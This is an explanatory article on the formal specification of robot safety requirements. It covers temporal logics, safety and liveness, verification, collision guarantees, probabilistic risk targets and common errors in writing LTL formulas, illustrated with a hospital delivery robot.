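# Formal specification of safety requirements for autonomous robots

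## What is a formal safety requirement?

A formal safety specification states in mathematical logic what a robot may and may not do. Engineers write one when a requirement in prose, such as "take care around patients", is too vague for a program to check. A program can check a robot against a formula, and can sometimes prove that the robot's design satisfies the formula in every situation the design allows for. These techniques are called formal methods. Software and hardware designers developed them first, and researchers have since tried them on robots for farms, nuclear sites, roads, aircraft and spacecraft.

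A hospital might use a robot to carry medicines from its pharmacy to its wards. Above all, the hospital wants the robot never to hit a person. This is a requirement, meaning something people want to be true in the world. A specification is a precise statement, here a formula, of what the robot's behaviour must satisfy. Turning the requirement into a specification involves several choices, and each of them can go wrong.

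### From a sentence to a formula

The first step is to choose a vocabulary of predicates, which are basic yes-or-no statements about the current moment. Four are enough for the delivery robot: *near* (a person is within one metre), *moving* (the robot is rolling), *hit* (the robot is in collision with a person) and *delivered* (the medicines have reached the ward). Facts that these predicates don't cover, such as whether the person nearby is on crutches, do not affect whether a formula is true.

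A trace records which predicates hold as time passes. Here is a short one.

| State | near | moving | hit | delivered | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes | no | no | The robot sets off down a corridor |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | A nurse steps out in front of it |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | The robot has stopped |
| 3 | no | no | no | no | The nurse has walked on |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no | The robot sets off again |
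| 5 | no | no | no | yes | The robot has parked at the ward |

After state 5 the robot stays parked and the last row repeats for ever, because the standard logic for traces works on infinite ones. That logic is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, trace to a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. LTL keeps the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time:

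- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and in every later state.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or in some later state.
- X φ ("next"): φ holds in the next state.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or in some later state, and φ holds in every state before that.

The hospital's sentence becomes G ¬hit. Every entry in the *hit* column is "no", so the trace satisfies the formula. The order of the symbols matters, because ¬G hit would forbid only a trace with a collision at every step. This mistake is easy to make. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a tutorial by Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), has ¬G epoxy where its text requires a robot to avoid the epoxy floor.

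G ¬hit is exact, but it gives a designer little guidance because it becomes false only at the moment of injury. A more useful rule constrains what the robot does beforehand, such as G (near → ¬moving), "whenever a person is near, the robot is not moving". The trace violates this rule at state 1, where the nurse has appeared and the robot is still rolling. No physical robot can stop instantly, so the designer might allow one step to react by writing G (near → X ¬moving). A person is near only in states 1 and 2, so this rule requires the robot to be still in states 2 and 3. It is still in both, so the trace satisfies the rule.

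"Until" is less innocent than it looks. Suppose the hospital wants the robot, once it has stopped for someone, to stay put until they have gone:

G ((near ∧ ¬moving) → (¬moving U ¬near))

The trace also satisfies this, since the robot waits in state 2 and the nurse has left by state 3. But φ U ψ is true only if ψ is true at some point. If a patient sits down beside the robot and never leaves, the formula is false, even though the robot has done nothing wrong.

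Operators can also be nested. GF charging means that the robot keeps returning to its charger forever, and G (call → F arrive) means that an arrival eventually follows every call. These formulas don't specify how long a step lasts. Tumova and colleagues note that some engineers log a new state whenever a predicate changes, while others sample at a fixed interval. Under the first convention, the "next" state could come ten milliseconds or ten minutes after the nurse appears.

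### Adding seconds and metres

Signal temporal logic, or STL, deals with both time and measurement. Maler and Ničković introduced it in 2004. Its predicates are thresholds on measured quantities, and its operators carry time limits. Let *d* be the distance in metres to the nearest person and *v* the robot's speed in metres per second. Then

G (d ≤ 1 → F[0, 0.5] v ≤ 0.01)

says that whenever a person is within a metre, the robot's speed falls to practically zero at some moment in the following half second. It leaves the robot free to start up again straight away. Writing F[0, 0.5] G[0, 2] v ≤ 0.01 after the arrow would make it stay still for two seconds. Maler and Ničković give an example of the same shape from circuit simulation, in which a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300.

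Because the predicates are numerical, STL can also give the margin, usually called robustness, by which a trace passes or fails. For example, the rule G (d ≥ 0.5) means "always keep half a metre away". If the robot measures distances of 2.0, 1.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.8 metres, the margins are 1.5, 0.7, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.3. "Always" takes the smallest, so the run passes by 0.2 metres. A run whose closest approach was 0.4 metres would fail with a margin of −0.1. The other operators work similarly. "Eventually" takes the largest value in its time window, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" flips the sign. A planner can then search for the route with the largest margin, whereas a true-or-false result would rank a route that barely avoids a violation the same as one that stays well clear. Margins need care when a formula mixes quantities. The margin of the stopping rule above compares metres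 with metres per second as plain numbers, so changing the units can change which of them determines the result.

STL's extra expressiveness makes verification and synthesis harder. Tumova and colleagues point out that these problems are generally decidable for LTL, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, but generally undecidable for STL.

### Safety and liveness

The word "safety" has a technical sense in this field that is both narrower and broader than the everyday one. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced this sense by dividing the properties to be proved about a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Earlier work on program proofs dealt with whether a program stops and whether its answer is then right. Lamport later recalled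 that few of the programs that interested him were supposed to stop, so he needed more general notions.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines the distinction between safety and liveness. A property P is a safety property if every trace that violates P has a finite prefix whose every continuation also violates P. P is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies P. G ¬hit is a safety property because, after a collision at state 40, no continuation can satisfy it. F delivered is a liveness property because a robot that has wandered the corridors for a week without delivering might still deliver tomorrow.

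The definitions of safety and liveness properties do not depend on harm. "The robot never plays music" is a safety property, while "the blood eventually reaches the operating theatre" is a liveness property, even if a patient's life depends on it.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. They use "until" as an example. The safety part of ¬moving U ¬near requires that the robot not move while the person is near. The liveness part requires that the person eventually leave, which the robot does not control, and this explains the trouble with the seated patient.

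"Stop within half a second" is a safety property, although it sounds like liveness because it promises a future event. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a "ghost monitor" that watches a trace one observation at a time and rejects a claim as soon as no possible future could make it true. The monitor can never reject the claim "whenever a person comes near, the robot eventually stops", because the robot might still stop later. With the half-second deadline, it can. Suppose a nurse comes within a metre at 3.0 seconds and the robot is still rolling at every moment up to and including 3.5 seconds. The monitor can reject the claim at 3.5 seconds, because stopping at 3.6 seconds would not undo the miss.

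This argument assumes that time keeps advancing past every deadline. In a mathematical trace where time approached 3.5 seconds without ever reaching it, the violation would never appear. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explains how this assumption can turn properties with deadlines into safety properties. *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable* (Ouaknine and Worrell) studies a "safety" fragment of a timed logic that covers both "always" rules and responses with a deadline. This helps robot designers, who can often replace a vague "eventually" with a deadline and get a rule whose violations someone can observe.

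### What software does with a specification

Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a model for one that violates a specification. The model consists of states, the possible steps between them, and a label on each state listing the predicates that hold there. A model checker typically turns the negation of the specification into a small machine that recognises bad traces, runs that machine alongside the model, and looks for a path that both allow. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample.

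*Introduction to Model Checking*, a set of lecture slides by Katoen (2013), describes three small programs that share a number *x*. One adds 1 if *x* is below 200, one subtracts 1 if *x* is above 0, and one sets *x* to 0 if *x* equals 200. Together they can push *x* outside the range 0 to 200, even though each looks harmless on its own. Suppose *x* is 200 and the second program checks that *x* is above 0. Before it subtracts, the third program resets *x* to 0. The second program then subtracts 1, and *x* becomes −1. A tester could run the programs for weeks without hitting that order of events, but an exhaustive search is bound to reach it.

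Synthesis instead constructs a controller from the specification. In the simplest case, where the robot alone decides what happens next, the software searches the combined graph of model and formula for a path that leads into a loop and satisfies the formula when the loop repeats forever. Where people or other outside forces can also act, Tumova and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which the controller must satisfy the formula against every move the model allows its opponent. The specification is realizable if such a controller exists. Designers often state their assumptions about the surroundings before the goal, and the two together are known as a contract. Synthesis can be difficult because the machine for an LTL formula can grow exponentially with the formula's length, although it is usually much smaller in practice.

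A runtime monitor checks the specification while the robot is operating. It needs no model, only the stream of predicate values, and it evaluates only the current trace. It therefore suits safety properties but is nearly useless for pure liveness properties, which no finite observation can refute. The choice of formula also determines whether the monitor can help prevent harm. A monitor for G ¬hit raises an alarm only after the robot has hit the nurse, while a monitor for the half-second stopping rule can trigger an emergency brake before the collision.

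*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024, selected from 20,764 search results in three databases. Of these, 90 papers, about half, used temporal logic to state properties, and 21 more used probabilistic versions of it. The next most frequent named family, notations based on sets, appeared in 15. Model checking appeared in 130 papers, runtime verification (monitoring) in 24, theorem proving in 18, plan synthesis in 17 and controller synthesis in 15, with some papers combining methods.

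Temporal logic was already in the lead in earlier research. *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019), which covers 2007 to 2018, counted 32 uses of logics to state properties, far more than of any other notation. The size of model checking's lead is less certain, because Azaiez and colleagues searched for model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving by name, which may have inflated the counts for all three. Their figures also describe publications, so they are little help in estimating how many working robots have a specification of any kind. Azaiez and colleagues suggest that temporal logic is popular partly because it is easier to explain to stakeholders, but they did not test this.

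### What a proof covers

When a model checker succeeds, it proves M ⊨ φ, "model M satisfies formula φ", which means that φ is true of every trace M can produce, including traces nobody thought to test. This is a theorem about M. Suppose that in M the robot stands still one step after it brakes, but on a freshly mopped floor the real robot slides for three steps and hits the nurse. The theorem is still correct because it describes only M. Katoen's slides list as a drawback that model checking is "only as 'good' as the system model".

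Making the model more pessimistic helps only up to a point. Tumova and colleagues discuss an underwater vehicle in currents of unknown strength. If its designers assume currents that are too weak, the vehicle may fail catastrophically. If they assume very strong currents, the software may find no workable plan. Tumova and colleagues therefore compute the strongest disturbance under which the vehicle can still meet its specification, so that an operator can compare it with the conditions on the day.

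Even a perfect model does not show whether φ is the right specification. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, while checking the specification itself is called validation. Course slides from UC Irvine, drawing on software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 definitions, summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" NASA's systems engineering handbook describes verification as proof that a product conforms to its requirements.

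A computer can do much of the verification because the model and the formula are both mathematical objects. Validation compares a formula with what people want, which nobody has written down in logic. For the delivery robot, someone has to ask the ward staff whether one metre is enough for a patient on crutches, whether a person lying on the floor counts as *near*, and what else the robot could do to a patient that no formula covers. NASA advises asking the validation question continually, especially in the earliest phases of a project, when changing the design is still cheap.

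## Why can a robot not simply be required never to collide?

The hospital's first formula was G ¬hit, "the robot is never in collision with a person". No controller can guarantee this. Even if the delivery robot parks in a corridor and switches off its motors, a nurse reading a chart can still walk into it. In synthesis terms, G ¬hit is not realizable, because the people around the robot can always make it false.

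The obvious repair is to count only collisions that happen while the robot is moving, which gives the rule G (moving → ¬hit). This rule is realizable, but a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies it vacuously, that is, only because the condition *moving* never holds. The same robot satisfies the stopping rule G (near → X ¬moving) and many other prohibitions, yet it never delivers any medicine. A useful collision rule must be possible for a robot to keep, but not just by staying still.

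### States from which no manoeuvre helps

A robot can be bound to break G ¬hit before it touches anything. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on motion planning, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall. No braking or steering can prevent the collision. Fraichard and Asama called such a situation an "inevitable collision state" in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). A state *s* is an inevitable collision state if every trajectory the robot could follow from *s* eventually leads to a collision.

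Fraichard (2014), in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, describes a robot inside a trash compactor, where one plate moves steadily towards another. If the moving plate is 6 metres away and travels at 0.5 m/s, it arrives after 12 seconds. A robot with a top speed of 1 m/s needs 4 seconds to reach the nearest exit, 4 metres to the side, so it has to leave within 8 seconds. At 9 seconds the plate is still 1.5 metres away, but the robot can no longer escape. Adding a second plate behind the first creates positions from which the robot could dodge either plate alone but not both, so a planner that checks obstacles one at a time can miss the danger. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that for warehouse robots, too, a state may already be unsafe when a moving obstacle is still a considerable distance away.

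To satisfy G ¬hit, a robot has to stay out of every inevitable collision state, and computing those states requires knowing where everything will be. In *Motion Safety with People*, Fraichard (2015) reports that researchers have built navigation methods that guarantee no collision when given a complete model of the future. Nobody has such a model of a hospital ward. A cautious designer can instead assume that people may go anywhere they can walk. Someone who can walk at 2 m/s may be anywhere within 10 metres after five seconds, and anywhere on the ward after a minute. Because the definition of an inevitable collision state has no time limit, these regions eventually cover the whole building. Every state then counts as an inevitable collision state, even standing still at the charger. Fraichard concludes that absolute motion safety among people is impossible to guarantee.

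Robots have nevertheless worked in crowds for years without often hitting people. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) examines several of these robots, including four museum and exhibition guides. None had noticeable collision problems, even though the guides' software treated every moving visitor as a stationary object. Fraichard conjectures that the visitors did all the avoiding, and that the same robots could have hit people if the visitors had been blind. This was never tested, but it is a reason to give visitors part of the credit when a museum robot has no collisions.

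### Four guarantees a robot can give

Fraichard's motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) define four such weaker guarantees and prove that a class of controllers provides them. They use the theorem prover KeYmaera and differential dynamic logic, which describes a controller's decisions together with the resulting physical motion.

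Their robot is a point that drives forward along arcs. At least once every ε seconds, its controller chooses to brake, stay stopped, or accelerate along a new curve. It may choose to accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is far enough away, so the robot's safety depends on the distance required. Below, *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the robot's speed and *u* the obstacle's speed. Each formula must hold throughout every run, as if G stood in front of it.

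Static safety means that the robot never touches anything (*d* > 0), provided that nothing else moves (*u* = 0). The safe distance must include the distance the robot needs to brake. A robot travelling at speed *v* and braking at *b* takes *v*/*b* seconds to stop and covers *v*²/2*b* metres, which is 0.25 metres at 1 m/s with braking of 2 m/s².

The controller may also be slow to react. In the worst case it has just begun to accelerate at rate *A* and will not decide again for ε seconds. With A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the robot covers εv + Aε²/2 = 0.105 metres in that time and speeds up to 1.1 m/s. Braking from 1.1 m/s instead of 1 m/s takes a further 0.0525 metres, which is A/b times the distance covered during the delay. Adding these terms gives the condition for accelerating:

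d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

For this robot the right-hand side is 0.25 + 0.1575, or about 0.41 metres.

The proof rests on a simpler inequality, d > v²/2b, which is true at the start because the robot begins at rest. Braking preserves it because the robot's stopping distance shrinks by as much as the robot travels. Accelerating preserves it because the longer condition includes room for a full ε seconds of acceleration. The argument also covers curves, since a curved path never takes the robot further from its starting point than a straight one of the same length. Because the proof uses symbols rather than specific numbers, the theorem holds for every speed, braking rate and reaction time.

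A robot that satisfies static safety can still pass a centimetre from someone's face. The theorem also no longer applies once people move, as they did around the museum guides.

Passive safety allows obstacles to move in any direction at up to a known speed *V*. In exchange, it holds the robot responsible only while it is driving:

v ≠ 0 → d > 0

This is G (moving → ¬hit) again, now with a controller that can do some driving. The robot needs its static distance plus whatever ground a person could cover before it comes to rest. It comes to rest after ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds, which is 0.1 + 0.55 = 0.65 seconds here. A person approaching at 2 m/s covers 1.3 metres in that time, so the total is about 1.71 metres. In symbols:

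d > v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The person's speed accounts for three quarters of the gap. Allowing for a runner at 4 m/s would raise the gap to about 3.01 metres. The guarantee no longer holds if someone moves faster than *V*, so Mitsch and colleagues also generate a monitor that checks whether reality still fits the model.

*Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) applies this guarantee to a robot arm that shares its workspace with a worker, so that the arm adds no kinetic energy of its own to any collision. The guarantee also prevents collisions altogether if everything that moves keeps to it.

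But passive safety doesn't limit where the robot stops. Mitsch and colleagues write that it lets a robot "go kamikaze" by stopping where an approaching obstacle can no longer avoid it. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a case based on a real robotaxi crash. The taxi began a turn across oncoming traffic at night because it calculated that a speeding car would slow down and turn off. The car did neither. The taxi made an emergency stop in the car's lane, and the crash injured several people. If the taxi was at rest on impact, it satisfied the passive safety condition, v ≠ 0 → d > 0.

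Passive safety also relies on a stopped robot being harmless, which may not be true of a walking robot. Industrial safety standards generally treat cutting the power as the way to make a machine safe, but *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that a walking humanoid without power falls over. Its safe state is standing upright, which depends on its balancing software continuing to work. Ding and colleagues used certified parts to build a safety system around a humanoid. They could give a safety rating to everything up to the stop command leaving the controller, but not to the robot's reaction to it.

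Passive friendly safety deals with the kamikaze stop. It keeps the passive rule and adds a requirement for when the robot has come to rest:

⟨obstacle⟩ (d > 0 ∧ u = 0)

The angle brackets mean "there is at least one way for the obstacle to behave such that". Here, the obstacle must have some way to stop without touching the robot. As well as *V*, the designer must now know the obstacle's longest reaction time τ and its weakest braking *b*ₒ. The safe distance grows by τV + V²/2bₒ. If a person walking at 2 m/s needs half a second to react and then slows down at 2 m/s², that adds 2 metres. The robot then needs 3.71 metres, compared with 0.41 metres for static safety.

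A person who could stop but doesn't will still hit the robot, and by this definition the person is at fault. The definition doesn't protect a patient who cannot stop as quickly as the designer assumed. It also allows the robot to park with plenty of room on all sides but in a place where it blocks an ambulance crew. Koopman and Widen mention automated vehicles obstructing emergency responders as one reason not to assume that stopping is always safe.

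The fourth guarantee weakens passive safety in a different direction. Under the passive rule a robot has to stop for someone close behind it, even if driving on would take it away from them, and a robot with no rear sensor cannot comply at all. Passive orientation safety limits the robot's responsibility to what it can see:

v ≠ 0 → (d > 0 ∨ (unseen ∧ |β| < γ))

*Unseen* means the obstacle was out of view when the robot chose its current curve. The angle γ is the width of the robot's field of view, and β is how far the robot has turned along the curve since then. While |β| stays below γ, the robot is still inside the area it could see when it chose the curve. The theorem again assumes a top speed *V* for obstacles, and anything outside the robot's view is responsible for avoiding a collision. A moving robot may therefore hit a child who runs in from the side, and two robots driving side by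 side with narrow forward sensors may collide when their paths cross. Mitsch and colleagues recommend this guarantee for structured spaces such as road lanes, where others can tell where a vehicle's sensors are pointed and where it is heading.

### Why progress needs a separate proof

None of the four formulas requires the robot to get anywhere. Mitsch and colleagues observe that a controller that is only safe would be easy to design ("just never move"), but their own safe distances can also force a robot to drive very slowly or stop. A robot with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, passing through a doorway with 0.25 metres of clearance, may drive at up to 0.61 m/s under static safety. Under passive safety, with obstacles that move at up to 1 m/s, the limit is 0.12 m/s. For a robot with stronger brakes but a slower reaction, facing obstacles that move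 at up to 2 m/s, the limit is zero.

The delivery robot has the same difficulty. Even when *v* is 0, the passive condition requires about 0.31 metres of clearance before the robot may set off, because a person could start towards it at 2 m/s. A patient who sits down closer than that can keep the robot from moving for as long as they stay there. Mitsch and colleagues give each obstacle its own top speed in a refined model, which lets the robot treat door frames as stationary, but not the patient, who could still get up and move towards it.

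Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Look Further* (2026) describes it as a conservative policy leaving a robot unable to move in a changing environment. Freezing also affects bystanders. *Walking with Robots* (2026) analyses video of a cleaning robot at an airport gate. The robot halts, and passers-by cannot tell whether it is giving way. As they start to walk round it, it sets off again into the path of a mother and child, who have to hurry to get past.

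Training a robot with rewards does not remove the conflict. *TASC* (2026) reports on service robots that learned to cross simulated crowds. The training penalized running out of time as heavily as colliding, which discouraged waiting. With ten pedestrians, the robot collided in 17.4% of runs, partly because the simulated pedestrians walk into a stopped robot. But six of eight retrained versions stood still even when there were no pedestrians. *TASC* recommends replacing the reward weight with an explicit safety constraint and simulating pedestrians who give way realistically.

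Progress is harder to prove than safety because other agents can prevent it. An obstacle could block the robot's path, wait for the robot to plan a detour and then block the detour. Mitsch and colleagues therefore had to assume that obstacles don't behave this way, and they proved progress only for narrow situations. In one, the robot drives along a straight lane with no obstacles and has to stop in a region around a waypoint. In another, the robot and a single obstacle cross the same intersection, and the obstacle must keep moving at or above a set speed.

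Their first proofs show only that the robot *can* reach its goal, meaning that it does so in at least one possible run. To prove that it always arrives by a deadline, they had to change the controller and remove its option to brake at any time. The deadline also has to be achievable. If the delivery robot starts from rest 20 metres from its goal region and approaches at 1 m/s, it needs 1 second to get up to speed, up to 20 seconds to drive there, half a second to brake and a tenth of a second to react, so any deadline above 21.6 seconds is enough. This guarantee applies to an empty lane, and none of the proofs covers the busy ward where a delivery robot would normally work.

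### Replacing "never" with a probability

Another option is to keep the original goal but not require certainty. Instead of G ¬hit, the specification might require that the probability of a collision during a delivery stay below one in a million. A planner can then distinguish a slightly risky state from a very risky one, whereas a worst-case analysis rejects both.

*Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* (Althoff et al.) assigns each state a collision probability, because a crowd creates so many inevitable collision states that a robot avoiding them all would have to stop and wait too often. The method predicts each person's position as a probability distribution and computes the chance of a collision in each short interval along a candidate trajectory. It then multiplies the chances of avoiding a collision in each interval and selects the trajectory with the highest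 product. The state's collision probability is the chance of a collision on that trajectory.

The result depends on modelling choices that can't be seen in the final number. In each interval, Althoff and colleagues count only the person who poses the greatest risk, so their figure is a lower bound. With three people who each pose an independent 5% risk, the formula gives 5%, while the true risk is about 14%. They also assume that people try to avoid the robot, which lowers the figure further. That may well be realistic, but it means the robot's safety score depends partly on people's help, like that of Fraichard's museum visitors.

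A proof's assumptions can also be probabilistic. Mitsch and colleagues suggest setting *V* two standard deviations above the average obstacle speed, which turns their guarantee into a safety probability. If walking speeds follow a normal distribution, about one person in 44 is faster than that. Few of those people will be heading straight for the robot, so the collision risk is much lower, but the theorem does not quantify it. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) similarly replaces worst-case human motion with regions that should contain the person's future position with a chosen level of confidence, and passes those regions to a controller with a safety proof.

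A probability bound can be proved from an assumed distribution, just as passive safety can be proved from an assumed top speed. The two approaches therefore differ less sharply than Fraichard suggests in holding that probabilistic models can only reduce risk, not give a strict guarantee. In practice, they differ in how their assumptions can be disproved. One sprinting visitor is enough to disprove an assumed top speed of 2 m/s, but no single event can disprove a distribution. Likewise, one trace in which the robot hits something while moving proves that it violated G (moving → ¬hit), whereas a collision is compatible with a one-in-a-million risk.

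A probability also needs a unit of exposure, such as an hour of operation. At a rate of one collision per million hours, a single robot would rarely collide, but a thousand robots that each run for 5,000 hours a year would have about five collisions a year.

Industrial standards already use rates of this kind, though for a narrower purpose. In a Siemens reference design that Ding and colleagues cite, the part of an emergency stop that processes the signal is rated to fail dangerously about once in 200 million hours. That rate includes only failures to do what the designers specified, so it excludes cases where the equipment works correctly but stopping is the wrong thing to do, as it was for the robotaxi.

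### Safer than a human driver?

The usual probabilistic target for automated vehicles is that they should cause no more harm than human drivers would. A German ethics commission adopted this standard in 2017 under the name "positive risk balance". Unlike absolute rules, it takes into account that the alternative to an imperfect machine is often an imperfect person. Kalra and Groves argued in the same year for deploying automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than people, since waiting for something better would lead to more deaths in the meantime.

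Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, accept the target as necessary but argue that it is not enough, partly because it is hard to measure whether a fleet meets it. Human drivers in the United States have about one road death per 74 million miles. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each. A fleet would need to drive roughly 220 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it beats the human rate, and if its software is updated along the way, the earlier miles may no longer count.

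The human rate is hard to determine. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. The average car is also older than a robotaxi and has fewer safety features, which can produce what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose a new vehicle has automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and driving software that causes some. The vehicle may be safer than the average car, yet it would be safer still with the software off. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

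The rest of Koopman and Widen's case would hold even if the measurements were perfect, because an average does not show who gets hurt or how. They imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, and every remaining one happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. They concede that outcomes this neat are unlikely, and they offer little direct evidence for their prediction that the public would reject such a trade-off. Their argument is strongest where the deaths follow a pattern that a design change could remove at reasonable cost, because a corrected vehicle is then an alternative to both the flawed vehicle and the human driver.

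They add that the law does not work by averages either. Someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and a good safety record should not excuse a computer that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian. On this view, some prohibitions must still apply to every trip. Unlike "never collide", "never enter on red" concerns the vehicle's own conduct, so other people's actions cannot violate it.

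However, robots that follow rules about conduct can still be in more collisions than human drivers. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi fleet that brakes so unexpectedly that other cars rear-end its taxis twice as often as they rear-end human-driven cars. The driver behind gets the blame every time. If the taxis have stopped by the time they are hit, all of these crashes are also consistent with passive safety. Koopman and Widen therefore want developers to beat the human baseline both on crashes their vehicles cause and on all crashes their vehicles are in.

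## How does a plain sentence become the wrong formula?

Like "never enter on red", the rule "when a person is near, the robot stops" concerns the machine's own conduct. An engineer has to turn it into a formula, but the sentence leaves open when the robot must stop, what triggers the rule and how long the stop lasts. Four formulas are all defensible translations:

- At once: G (near → ¬moving)
- At the next step: G (near → X ¬moving)
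- Eventually: G (near → F ¬moving)
- Within half a second: G (near → F[0, 0.5] ¬moving)

No two of them are equivalent. Suppose the robot logs a state every 0.2 seconds and is rolling unless the table says otherwise.

| Trace | At once | Next step | Eventually | Within 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is near in one state. The robot is still in that state and rolling in the next. | satisfied | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
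| Someone is near in two states. The robot rolls through the first, then is still for two states. | violated | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Someone is near in one state. The robot rolls on for a minute and then stops. | violated | violated | satisfied | violated |

The top trace separates "next step" from the other three formulas, and the middle trace separates "at once" from the other three. The bottom trace separates "eventually" from "within half a second". The top trace also shows that "next step" is not just a more lenient version of "at once", since a robot can obey either one and break the other.

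The trigger is ambiguous too. "When a person is near" could mean whenever someone is near or only when someone comes near. All four formulas above use the first reading, so they apply afresh in every state in which the person is still there. With the second reading, "at once" becomes

(near → ¬moving) ∧ G ((¬near ∧ X near) → X ¬moving)

The first part covers someone who is near at the start, and the second covers a state where nobody is near followed by a state where somebody is. If a nurse comes near and the robot stops for two states, then drives on with the nurse still beside it, the trace satisfies this formula but violates G (near → ¬moving).

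If a person coming near triggers the stop, someone also has to decide how long the robot stays still, which might be two seconds or as long as the person is there. If a nurse hurries past in one second and the robot then sets off, it satisfies the second version but violates the first. If a patient lingers for ten seconds and the robot sets off after three, it satisfies the first version but violates the second. Some choices produce equivalent requirements. For example, "Stop when someone comes near and stay still for as long as they are there" permits exactly the same traces as G (near → ¬moving). Researchers therefore usually compare formulas by the traces they permit rather than by their symbols.

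### How often people get it wrong

Two researchers at Brown University attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The incident led to *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), a study of how well people who use LTL understand it.

In the first of four rounds, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them, which brought up confusions that an expert might not have thought to test. The most revealing questions became a survey, which 57 students on the same course took a year later. In the third round, 29 researchers, most of whom worked on formal methods, took a shorter version. Finally, 11 students took a version about a robotic locomotive while explaining their reasoning aloud.

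The survey asked participants to judge whether a trace satisfies a formula, translate a formula into English, and write a formula for an English sentence. Writing formulas was the hardest task. In the three later rounds, participants got 47%, 28% and 47% of these formulas wrong, where 28% was the researchers' error rate. The error rates for translating formulas into English were 23%, 15% and 24%.

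*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports five more surveys. In one, 24 people, mostly attendees of a symposium on temporal logic in AI, got 32 formulas wrong, about a third of those they wrote. Students on a course about self-programming agents got 21% wrong one year and 25% the next. Students of embedded systems got 66% wrong after reading a textbook, and 63% on a harder survey after a lecture.

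These figures don't measure how many working specifications are wrong. The researchers picked questions that people had got wrong before, and participants were not meant to test their formulas with software. The symposium attendees were also short of time, and they wrote most answers twice, once for infinite traces and once for finite ones, so one wrong idea could count as two errors. But the sentences were very short, mostly about coloured lights on a panel, and people who work with temporal logic for a living still got many of them wrong.

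The most common writing error in the 2022 study was a missing "always". An engineer who writes near → ¬moving instead of G (near → ¬moving) constrains only the first state of the trace. If the delivery robot begins its shift with nobody nearby, it satisfies the formula even if it moves near people for the rest of the day.

"Until" causes more trouble in reading. LTL's U is strong, so the second event has to happen. The weak version, W, is also true if the first condition holds forever. About half of the students in the second round and nine of the eleven in the fourth confused the two. Suppose a robot must keep its arm folded until it reaches the ward, and it breaks down on the way with its arm folded. Then *folded* W *at_ward* is true and *folded* U *at_ward* is false. An engineer who only wants to protect passers-by needs W, but one who wrongly believes that W guarantees arrival will accept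 a robot that never reaches the ward.

Another frequent error puts a condition at the wrong time step. Suppose the robot must dispense a dose exactly once. This formula is correct:

¬dispense U (dispense ∧ X G ¬dispense)

Without the X, the formula requires the robot to both dispense and not dispense in the same state, because G includes the present state. One of the 29 researchers made this mistake with a red light.

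A more dangerous attempt at the same sentence is F (dispense ∧ X G ¬dispense), "at some point the robot dispenses a dose and never does so again". A robot that gives a patient five doses and then stops satisfies this formula, because it never dispenses again after the fifth dose. People who write it seem to assume that F refers to the first dose. Fifteen students and two formal methods researchers made this mistake in the 2022 study, as did fourteen people in the later surveys, and Greenman and colleagues found it in a published robotics paper. Synthesis would expose the version without X, because no controller can satisfy it, but could produce a controller for the version with X without any warning.

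Some of these mistakes may come more from English than from logic. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, Gordon reanalysed the wrong formulas from the third and fourth rounds of the 2022 study, which used sentences reworded for clarity. Known features of English could account for 12 of the 15 mistakes by researchers and 12 of the 25 by students.

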